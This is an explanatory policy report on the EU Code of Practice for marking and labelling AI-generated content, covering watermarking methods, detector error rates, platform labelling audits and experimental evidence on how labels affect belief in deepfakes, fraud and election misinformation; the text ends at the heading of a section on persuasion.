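# The EU Code on Labelling AI-Generated Content: What It Does for AI Safety and Epistemic Security

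## What does the Code require, and which harms is it meant to reduce?

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Labelling Code) is a voluntary European Union document that sets out how companies can meet two legal duties. The first is to mark the output of generative AI systems so that software can recognise it, and the second is to label some AI-made content so that people can recognise it. Both duties are binding under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Six independent experts drafted the Labelling Code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026).

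### Who marks and who labels

Article 50 contains four transparency duties, and the Labelling Code deals with two of them. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems and place them on the market, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deep fakes and some published text. The Code also covers Article 50(5), which requires that people get this information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. The Code does not cover the duty to make chatbots disclose that they are machines or the duty concerning systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

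The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of Article 50, give examples of providers and deployers. A company that offers an image generator in the EU is a provider, wherever it has its headquarters. A firm that uses the generator to put a celebrity into an advertisement is a deployer. A person who makes a deep fake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media is neither, and has no duty to label it. The generator's provider must still mark the file, even if the deep fake is only for a family Christmas card. Platforms that only carry other people's content also have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

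The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads this broadly, so a realistic person who could exist counts, and the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. The definition covers a synthetic politician giving a speech, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

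### What providers must do

For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) prescribes two layers of marking. The first is metadata, a record attached to the file that states whether AI made or altered the content. The provider signs this record cryptographically so that later tampering is detectable. Because a screenshot leaves the metadata behind, the second layer is a watermark, an imperceptible signal inside the pixels or sound samples themselves, which a matching detector can find. The Code requires both layers on the grounds that no single technique is yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as Article 50(2) requires.

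Free-form text, such as the words in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Providers must watermark text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process; 200 is roughly 150 English words). The drafters did not expect watermarks to reach even basic reliability in shorter text, so the requirement excludes most text messages and many social media posts. Computer code, spelling corrections and translations also need no mark, but AI summaries and substantial paraphrases do.

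The marking must withstand ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, or printing and scanning. Providers must also test it against deliberate attack. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and each provider tests against its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally free of charge, because a mark is useless without a way to read it. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge people who submit very large volumes. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access without a volume limit. Bontcheva and colleagues do not name banks among these groups, but a bank can use any tool open to the public. A provider may restrict its detector for free-form text to verified experts, because weak results could mislead everyone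 else.

Metadata already has common standards, but watermarks do not, and one company's detector will generally miss another company's watermark. A person who does not know which system made a picture may therefore have to try several companies' tools. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors through a common method for routing queries, a public "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector, or a joint tool.

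### What deployers must do

Deployers who sign commit to putting a visible "AI" icon, or an equivalent label, on deep fakes. The Commission supplies a free icon in three versions: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one. In user tests across several member states, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The label must be recognisable without a click. On video it appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people take clips and screenshots. Audio opens with a spoken disclaimer. The requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. A film, for example, can carry its notice in the credits.

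Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It is exempt if a human has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publication. The European Commission requires the review to include at least fact-checking, so a grammar check is not enough. Most established newsrooms will presumably qualify for the exemption. A chatbot's answer to a single user is not a publication, so a persuasive private conversation needs no deployer label. The provider still tells the user that they are talking to a machine and watermarks longer replies.

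### Legal force and take-up

The Commission judged the Labelling Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same on 9 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. The duty has therefore covered every system in scope for only a few days, and there is almost no record of how it works in practice. Content generated before August does not need to be marked retroactively.

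Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but it changes how supervisors treat a company. They will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must justify their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

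About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, including 56 that had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include many advertising agencies, consultancies and news sites, along with larger organisations such as Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Few of these deployers were likely to pass off a fake as real anyway. The provider section matters more for security because it also covers content made by people who would never sign the Code.

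### The harms, and what a label can say about them

The opening recital (a statement of reasons) by Bontcheva and colleagues lists five risks: misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The Commission's guidelines also list damage to democratic processes and to trust in society.

A later recital sets a much narrower aim, which is to tell people that content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. In one of the Commission's examples, a meteorological institute must label an AI-written storm warning that it posts without human review, even if the warning is accurate. The labelling duty does not cover false rumours that people write without AI.

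Labels would therefore help with some of the five harms more than others. They help most with impersonation, because a notice of AI origin reveals that the voice on a recording does not belong to the person it imitates. Much fraud and consumer deception also relies on hiding the origin of content, such as an invented endorsement or a flattering synthetic picture of a product. Labels help less with misinformation, because knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text does not establish whether it is true. It is even less clear how much they help with manipulation at scale, since a persuasive argument may be just as persuasive with a label.

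Researchers who study these harms together often use the term epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's capacity to dependably protect how it produces, spreads and assesses reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, defines it as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange reliable and trustworthy information. Both definitions concern the whole system rather than the quality of single items. A country full of fakes can still be fairly secure if people identify them quickly. Loss of trust in genuine recordings can make a country insecure even when fakes are rare. Marks and labels mainly help people assess information and do little to produce more of it.

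*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes workshops in which 30 experts worked through four invented crises, including a bank run driven by disinformation. Seven areas for intervention came up in all four, including local news, media literacy, cybersecurity and provenance, which includes digital signatures and watermarking. The experts saw "no silver bullets". Their judgements about these hypothetical events support including provenance among the interventions, but provide no estimate of how much harm it would prevent.

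Seger cites the real case of a person who put £76,000 into a non-existent fund after scammers circulated fabricated videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance journalist. A mark on such a video could have exposed the scam. Seger also cites false rumours about Metro Bank, which spread on WhatsApp in 2019 and prompted withdrawals from the solvent bank. A marking rule would not have helped there, because the rumours spread without deepfakes.

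### The case for the Code

The best argument for the Labelling Code is that marking by default can catch wrongdoers who would never label their own work. A fraudster who clones a voice will ignore the deployer's duty to label it, but may well use a commercial tool whose provider must mark the output whoever the user is. To get an unmarked file, the fraudster has to know about the mark and then strip it or find another tool. Some will do so, which takes time and skill they did not need before, but others will not know about the mark or will not bother.

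Marks also make AI content easier to check. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The European Commission expects machine-readable marks to help them detect AI content and label it themselves. One automatic check at upload could then serve millions of viewers. A fact-checker can download a signed detection result that identifies the exact file, which is useful when someone disputes the finding. A bank could run the same kind of check on a recording or an identity photograph before it releases money. The alternative is forensic detection, which looks for traces that generation leaves in unmarked content. The Code's drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements.

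Supporters also hope the Code will make genuine content easier to defend. A politician caught on tape can call the recording a deep fake, and the benefit of that excuse is known as the liar's dividend. If the major tools mark their output, the absence of a mark weakens the excuse, but only slightly, because unmarked tools exist. A verifiable record of where the genuine recording came from and what has happened to it since, known as provenance information, would be much better evidence. The Loop's *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media* presents such records as an alternative to after-the-fact detection that needs supporting standards, liability rules and audits. The Code encourages but does not require providers to add richer provenance information, and it does not call for anyone to sign authentic photographs. Any help for genuine content would come mostly from signing and checking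 tools that the Code helps to spread.

People already find AI content increasingly hard to recognise, and forensic traces may fade as generators improve. A watermark is added deliberately, so it does not depend on the generator making mistakes. Standards, detectors and public habits take years to build, which favours starting while many fakes are still recognisable. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) makes a related argument about global catastrophic risks (GCR). It argues that epistemic security deserves priority because the level a society needs to handle its crises is rising, not because the present level is especially dire. By that reasoning, even a mediocre first version of the Code could be worth having, provided that it improves. The Code leaves room for improvement, since a replacement detector must still read older marks and the Commission's AI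 Office will review the text at least every two years.

These benefits depend on five successive steps, whose success rates multiply. If each step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure, for illustration), all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

1. The provider marks the content. Article 50 makes this compulsory for systems in scope.
2. The mark survives editing, re-uploading and attempts to remove it. Providers must design for this as far as is technically feasible, while platforms have only encouragement to leave marks intact.
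3. Someone checks. Providers must supply a detector, but Article 50 does not oblige a platform, a bank or a voter to use it.
4. The result reaches the person who needs it, in time. On social media this is largely up to the platform.
5. That person acts on it, by stopping a payment, for example, or by discounting a video before voting.

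## Will AI-generated content carry a mark that someone checks?

Marking works better than the later steps, when someone has to find the mark and show the result to the people who need it. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026, before the duty covered older systems, and found machine-readable signs of AI origin in 15 of them. Free-form text is the hardest case, because its only mark is a watermark hidden in the choice of words.

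### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several acceptable candidates for each. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next. Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking system instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words to tilt the choice towards certain candidates. Readers don't notice, because the system favours "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. A detector with the same key can work out which candidates the key favoured at each point and count how often they appear.

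Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It runs a small tournament for each token. The software draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and gives each a score derived from the key and the preceding words. The higher score wins each pairing. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, set out how strong the tilt is in the simplest version, with a single round and scores of 0 or 1. In unmarked text, about half the tokens score 1. In marked text the expected share is

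1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and nothing else is possible, C is 0.5 and the share rises to 62.5%. If only one word will do, as when a sentence names Newton's *Principia* and must continue with "Mathematica", C is 1 and there is no tilt at all.

Each token adds only a little evidence, so the detector needs a fairly long passage to distinguish a tilt from chance. If editing halves the average tilt, the detector needs about four times as much text for the same confidence, and a thorough rewrite can leave no detectable tilt. The Code requires marks to withstand paraphrasing only "to the extent technically feasible", which weakens the requirement considerably for text.

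### How often a text detector is right

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts with and without the watermark. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked answers (a 1% false-positive rate), the detector caught 39% of the watermarked prose at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's watermarking requirement begins. At 400 tokens it caught 56% on one model and 59% on the other.

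The detector did little better than chance on 364 programming problems. A model has few free choices when it writes a program, and more than a quarter of the programs came out identical with and without the watermark.

These figures measure the method, not any company's deployed system. Nemecek and colleagues used the default settings and a simple detector that averages the scores. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, and Google distributes a trained detector, so a deployed system could do better on unedited text. Any system will do worse on edited text. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing.

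How much to trust a flag also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose someone runs a detector with these error rates over a million texts of 200 tokens each.

| | 10% of texts are marked | 1% of texts are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags (39% of marked texts) | 39,000 | 3,900 |
| False flags (1% of unmarked texts) | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 28% |

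When marked text is rare, most of the same detector's flags are wrong. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a text is unmarked. In the 10% case, the detector misses 61,000 marked texts, so about 6% of the texts it passes are marked, compared with 10% of all texts. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more marked text.

The Code allows text detectors to be restricted to verified experts until better ones exist. This is sensible because an expert can treat a flag as one clue among several, but it may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a text. As a further safeguard, Delbianco and colleagues suggest letting the detector return "inconclusive" and setting separate limits on wrongly attributing a text and wrongly clearing it. Google's released detector already has an "uncertain" result.

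Outsiders do not yet know what these error rates are in commercial use. The AI Act requires marks to be "reliable", but *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define the word for systems whose output varies from one run to the next. The Code defines reliability as accuracy in telling marked content from other content, but sets no required level of accuracy.

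### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark all their text, worldwide, with no option to turn it off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, although Google had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without much public reaction. Nemecek and colleagues group the complaints into four: that the watermark makes the output worse, that it secretly identifies users, that it is easy to remove, and, contradicting the third, that it is impossible to escape.

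Other critics had narrower objections. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argued that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who write a release themselves and use Claude only to tidy or translate it could end up with an AI signature on their own work.

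Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and carries no information about the user. It said that when Claude lightly proofreads a text, it usually adds too few of its own words for the watermark to be detected, whereas a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. It also conceded that a detector cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

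Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can verify neither the complaints nor the assurances. To test whether the watermark affects quality, outsiders would need answers from the same Claude model with and without it, which Anthropic has not released. The complaint that the watermark could identify users is even harder to check. SynthID-Text adds no user information to the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace text to a customer by finding the key that matches. Outsiders cannot test whether a company does this. People could check only one assurance on Claude itself, that the text has no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and it held up.

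Their own tests suggest that the complaint about quality is mostly wrong for this method. On the two open models, the watermark changed prose no more than a different random seed did. It reduced the share of correct programs by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Claude may use different settings, so these results may not apply to it.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The audit had the model choose among four words after different strings of digits and checked whether its preferences shifted with the digits. Ten initial set-ups found no shift in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in that model but not in two unmarked Claude models. However, the marked model refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others.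 Under rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, the result was inconclusive. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. The audit gives only weak evidence that the watermark exists, and it did not measure how often the detector errs.

Access has since improved. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has extended text watermarks to its older models, though the watermarks are unreliable on six of them under some settings. It has also opened its detector in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, who may now be able to measure the detector's errors on texts whose origin they know. Testing the complaints about quality and identity would also require matched outputs and an independent audit of the keys, neither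 of which the Code requires. Signatories must show their compliance documents to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish their test results.

### Content that never gets a mark

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the marking rules. A company that builds a service on such a model and offers it in the EU must mark the output, but a person who runs the model at home has no such duty. The first draft of the Code required signatories to build marks into the weights of open models during training, but the second draft dropped this requirement. The human rights organisation WITNESS asked the drafters to restore it in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*, and warned that disinformation actors who use open weights would face "zero friction".

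The objection to the requirement was that it was not feasible, since modifying an open model can remove the mark. WITNESS accepted that this is a real problem and proposed dividing the work. Developers would mark the base model, those who adapt it would preserve the mark where they could, and hosting sites would check that it was still there. The final Code did not restore the requirement. It only encourages developers to watermark at the model level, and those who release open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. WITNESS is right that this leaves determined actors an easy way around the Code, but its submission gives no estimate of how much deceptive content they make this way.

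The exemption for private individuals, who don't have to label their deep fakes, is a smaller gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues think it could cover a large share of social media users. Commercial tools still mark the files exempt users make, but files made at home with an open-weight model may carry neither a mark nor a label.

Marking at the source still reaches everyone who uses a popular tool, and the law seems to have made a difference to whether companies do it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) argues that companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, since disclosure may put customers off, and that policy may be needed to get them to do it. OpenAI's history fits this argument. It built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it had not released it, for reasons that included false accusations and the burden on non-native speakers. Anthropic says that it introduced its watermark to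 comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region, so the EU requirement also affects text that nobody in Europe will read.

### What social networks do with the marks

The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but does not require them.

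In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using 15 search terms related to systemic risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI. They examined a random 500 by hand and found 75 that met the European Commission's definition of a deep fake, 43 of them from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a platform label. The median deep fake in the sample had 160,000 views.

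The sample was only 43 posts, so from sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 20% and 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They could not tell why a given deep fake had no label. Its maker may have used an unmarked tool or removed the mark, or the platform may have overlooked it.

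Their upload test comes closer to isolating the platform's role. They made 59 uploads of their 17 generated files from an empty account and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing from OpenAI, although those files carried both signed metadata and a watermark. Free public tools could read these marks, so the failure lay with the platforms, not the marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues see progress since an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which covered fewer AI tools and found labels on only 14% of uploads to Instagram and about a third of uploads to TikTok.

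The researchers also downloaded their posts where they could, to check which marks survived. The platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect were still there. This is good evidence that the Code is right to call for two layers of marking, at least for images and video, because a second platform that receives the same file can still find the watermark.

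A label can also be hard to see. About 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

Platforms report removing synthetic content far more often than labelling it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, looked at an EU database of the moderation decisions that platforms report. Between September 2023 and April 2026, it recorded about 130 million removals under the heading "synthetic media" and 1.4 million labels. These figures may overstate how much platforms favour removal over labelling, because platforms may have removed the content for reasons unrelated to AI and may apply many labels that never enter the database.

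### How much AI use calls for a label?

Even a platform that reads every mark has to decide which ones to show. Sekwenz lists beauty filters, AI-written captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces as borderline cases, and argues that the test should be whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. A mark may record that AI altered a photograph, but it can't show whether the change was material.

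People also find the question difficult. Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote a detailed codebook and practised with it, yet their agreement on the main judgements was only 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They found videos that mix real and generated segments especially hard to classify. If specialists with time to discuss each case disagree this often, platforms sorting millions of posts are unlikely to be consistent.

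WITNESS raised a related problem with the second draft. That draft called for separate "generated" and "manipulated" labels without shared definitions, so two platforms could label the same video differently. The final Code requires only the basic "AI" sign and makes the extra wording optional. This removes some of the inconsistency, but a viewer who sees only the sign cannot tell whether the video has a retouched background or shows an invented event.

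When people and AI write a text together, there may be no clear way to mark which parts the AI wrote. Schmitt and colleagues examined automated fact-checking, where a model drafts, an editor revises and the model may draft again. They found no common format for recording who contributed what, and argue that repeated editing degrades the marks until nobody can tell the human and AI contributions apart.

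### Which detector to ask

Trying several companies' detectors in turn is slow and makes a false positive more likely. A fact-checker might run an unmarked text through ten detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags the text is almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

The Code sets an interoperability deadline of 2 February 2027, which is meant to make the right detector easier to find. Of the options open to signatories, a public signpost that names the right detector would reduce false flags the most, because a fact-checker would run one test instead of ten. A shared service that queries every detector would save time but would need stricter thresholds to keep the combined error rate down. Nemecek and colleagues propose that each provider's detector return a score with stated error rates so that users can weigh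 the results, but the Code does not require this.

Interoperability should also remove one excuse platforms have for not checking uploads, since they could check content from many AI tools through a single connection. Platforms would still have to choose to do so, because the Code only encourages signatories to work with them on building detection into their services.

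## Do labels protect people from election manipulation, fraud and AI persuasion?

Even when a mark survives and a platform displays it, the benefit depends on how people respond to the label. In experiments, specific labels help people a good deal in recognising artificial content, but they only partly reduce the influence of fake images and videos, and hardly reduce the influence of written arguments.

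### Recognising a fake and discounting it

People need help identifying deepfakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants saw four genuine videos and one deepfake, and were warned that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged only the deepfake, while nearly half flagged more than one video. The general warning may have made people suspicious of genuine videos too, which is a reason to label individual items instead.

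The Commission's user tests of the EU icon were also about recognition, and they favoured versions with an explicit word. The law firm Bird & Bird, cited in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), suggests that the Code leaves that word optional because calling a work "generated" could imply that it has no human author and so no copyright. A clearer icon is useful, but the tests don't show that people who notice it believe the content less.

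Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, measured separately whether viewers recognised a deepfake and whether it influenced them. In the most detailed of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official admit to a bribe in what looked like secret footage. Some participants saw a deepfake, others saw a real actor, and a control group saw a version in which background noise drowned out the confession. Before watching, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then answered two questions on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

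| What participants saw | Is the video a deepfake? | Is the official guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 0.27 | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 1.88 | 0.62 |
| Confession drowned out (control) | 0.00 | −0.29 |

The specific warning made people much surer that the video was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings barely more than the general warning did. It removed about 63% of the video's influence, or 1.52 points of the 2.43-point gap in guilt ratings between unwarned viewers and the control group. That percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The video still had some influence even on people who said they believed the warning.

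Participants may have reasonably treated the video as a clue within the story, because they had to judge a fictional official on almost no other evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

In the first experiment of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the UK read a briefing about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a politician. The warning went further than an EU label by adding that the content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers still rated the politician guiltier than people who saw no video. The warning explained about 27% of the variation in whether viewers thought the video was fake, but only about 13% of the variation in their guilt ratings. The case was again fictional, so the doubt about framing remains.

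### How much a label changes belief in an image

Labels on still images have a modest effect on what people believe. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total for *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the first label moves the average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and the second to about its 39th.

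In the second experiment, a label disclosing that the image was AI-generated and warning that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The Code's label resembles the weaker "AI-generated" version, because it discloses the content's origin but doesn't indicate whether it is true. Labels that mentioned only AI origin also had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

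It is unclear whether stronger wording works better. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested German versions of "AI-generated" and "Misleading" and found that both labels reduced people's belief that the pictured event had happened by almost the same amount (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations). They suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful, regardless of its exact meaning.

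### What happens to content without a label

If people get used to labels on AI content, they may start to trust whatever lacks one. The German experiment mainly studied this implied authenticity effect. In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each, half with genuine photographs and half with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

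More trust in unlabelled AI images would be harmful, but more trust in genuine photographs is a benefit. Trust increased by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Only the increase for genuine photographs was statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

A rough calculation suggests that labels still reduce belief in deepfakes overall. Suppose platforms label 33% of deepfakes, the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in risk-related searches, and that belief falls by 0.091 for those and rises by 0.019 for the rest. Average belief in deepfakes then falls by about 0.017 (0.33 × 0.091 − 0.67 × 0.019). The extra trust in unlabelled deepfakes would outweigh the benefit only if platforms labelled fewer than about 17%. This assumes that the extra trust stays the same however many deepfakes carry labels.

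The calculation also leaves out falsehoods that involve no AI, where the side effect may do more damage. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people about true and false claims paired with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but increased belief in false claims with human-made images and made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. An old flood photograph with a false caption could become more convincing because the fakes around it carry labels. In an experiment by Teng Lin, described in ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, labels similarly reduced trust in true science posts and increased it in false ones.

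One remedy is to label trustworthy content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which "Verified" labels offset a similar side effect. The research programme AlgoSoc proposed a quality label for AI-assisted content in its contribution to the Code's drafting, partly so that people would not wrongly assume that a human made unlabelled content. The final Code does not require such a label.

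### When a politician calls real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the support a politician gains by falsely denying genuine evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses raised doubt about what was true, and others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false denial increased support and worked better than silence or an apology.

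The denials worked against text reports but were largely ineffective against video. But the results first came out in 2023, when convincing fake videos were harder to make, so denials of video may work better today. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

Warnings about deepfakes could make such denials easier to believe. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning lowered guilt ratings for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A public campaign about deepfakes might have the same effect on a genuine recording of a politician. Fact-checking seems to be a better defence. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the liar's dividend research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the support a politician gains from such a denial. The Code's marks do little to counter these denials, because a recording without a mark is not necessarily genuine.

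### Elections

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite small audits by the research organisation AI Forensics that covered French elections in 2024 and 2026, Polish elections, and the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025. Most of the AI-generated posts found in the audits were unlabelled. In France in 2024, political campaigns used AI imagery. The Code is most likely to work on campaigns like these, because a party is easy to identify and has a reputation to protect, unlike an anonymous account.

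The number of unlabelled posts is weak evidence of their effect on votes, and experiments suggest that the effect of a deepfake varies widely. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers showed people homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals. The videos planted false memories and in some cases reduced reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text. The study also lacked the competing news of a real campaign.

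Recognising a fake may not fully protect the person it depicts either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers largely recognised altered videos of politicians as fake, but the politicians' reputations suffered anyway.

Sceptics take the comparison with text as evidence that AI matters less than people fear. If a typed rumour works as well as a deepfake, a liar can avoid the label by typing the rumour instead. Most misinformation may not involve AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of X posts with community notes, which are corrections written by users. Only 11% of the notes referred to AI generation. Sceptics also argue that demand matters more than supply, because people look for claims that suit them and already have more than they can read. In line with this, Clark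 and Lewandowsky cite research finding that people are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with its content.

These are good reasons not to expect labels to reduce election misinformation much, but weaker reasons to leave deepfakes unlabelled. An average over many fakes can hide the rare one that appears to show a candidate confessing just before polling day. A label can expose that video faster than a journalist can investigate the alleged confession. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines for the largest platforms already recommend labelling deepfakes clearly and keeping the labels when people reshare the content.

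### Fraud

Fraudsters will not label their own fakes, and the threat of a fine adds little deterrence for people whose conduct is already criminal. *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for Mozilla (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), gave visible labels a low rating for this reason and because a label may not prevent harm or repair it afterwards. The German internet industry association eco also warned in August 2026 that labelling alone does not prevent deception.

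A platform that detects the provider's mark can add the label the fraudster left off. In principle, this should work better against a fake endorsement than against a political argument, because an endorsement gives viewers no reason to trust an advertisement once they know the celebrity never made it. But an "AI" label alone doesn't show that the endorsement is fake. A legitimate company may use an AI version of a celebrity with their consent, and its advertisement must carry the same label as the scam. To tell the two apart, the platform must also check who placed the advertisement and whether the celebrity consented, so the mark is useful here mainly for prompting that check.

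A bank can check only the files it receives. It can check an identity photograph that an applicant submits, but when a customer sends money after watching a fake investment video, the bank sees only the payment. To check the video, the bank would have to ask what prompted the transfer and get the customer to share the file. A live call with a cloned voice is even harder to check, because there may be no recording.

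False alarms are easier to tolerate in these cases than in a public accusation of fakery. A bank that gets a positive result can ask for another form of identification or delay a payment for an hour. A negative result should not reassure the bank, because some AI tools don't mark their output.

### Persuasion

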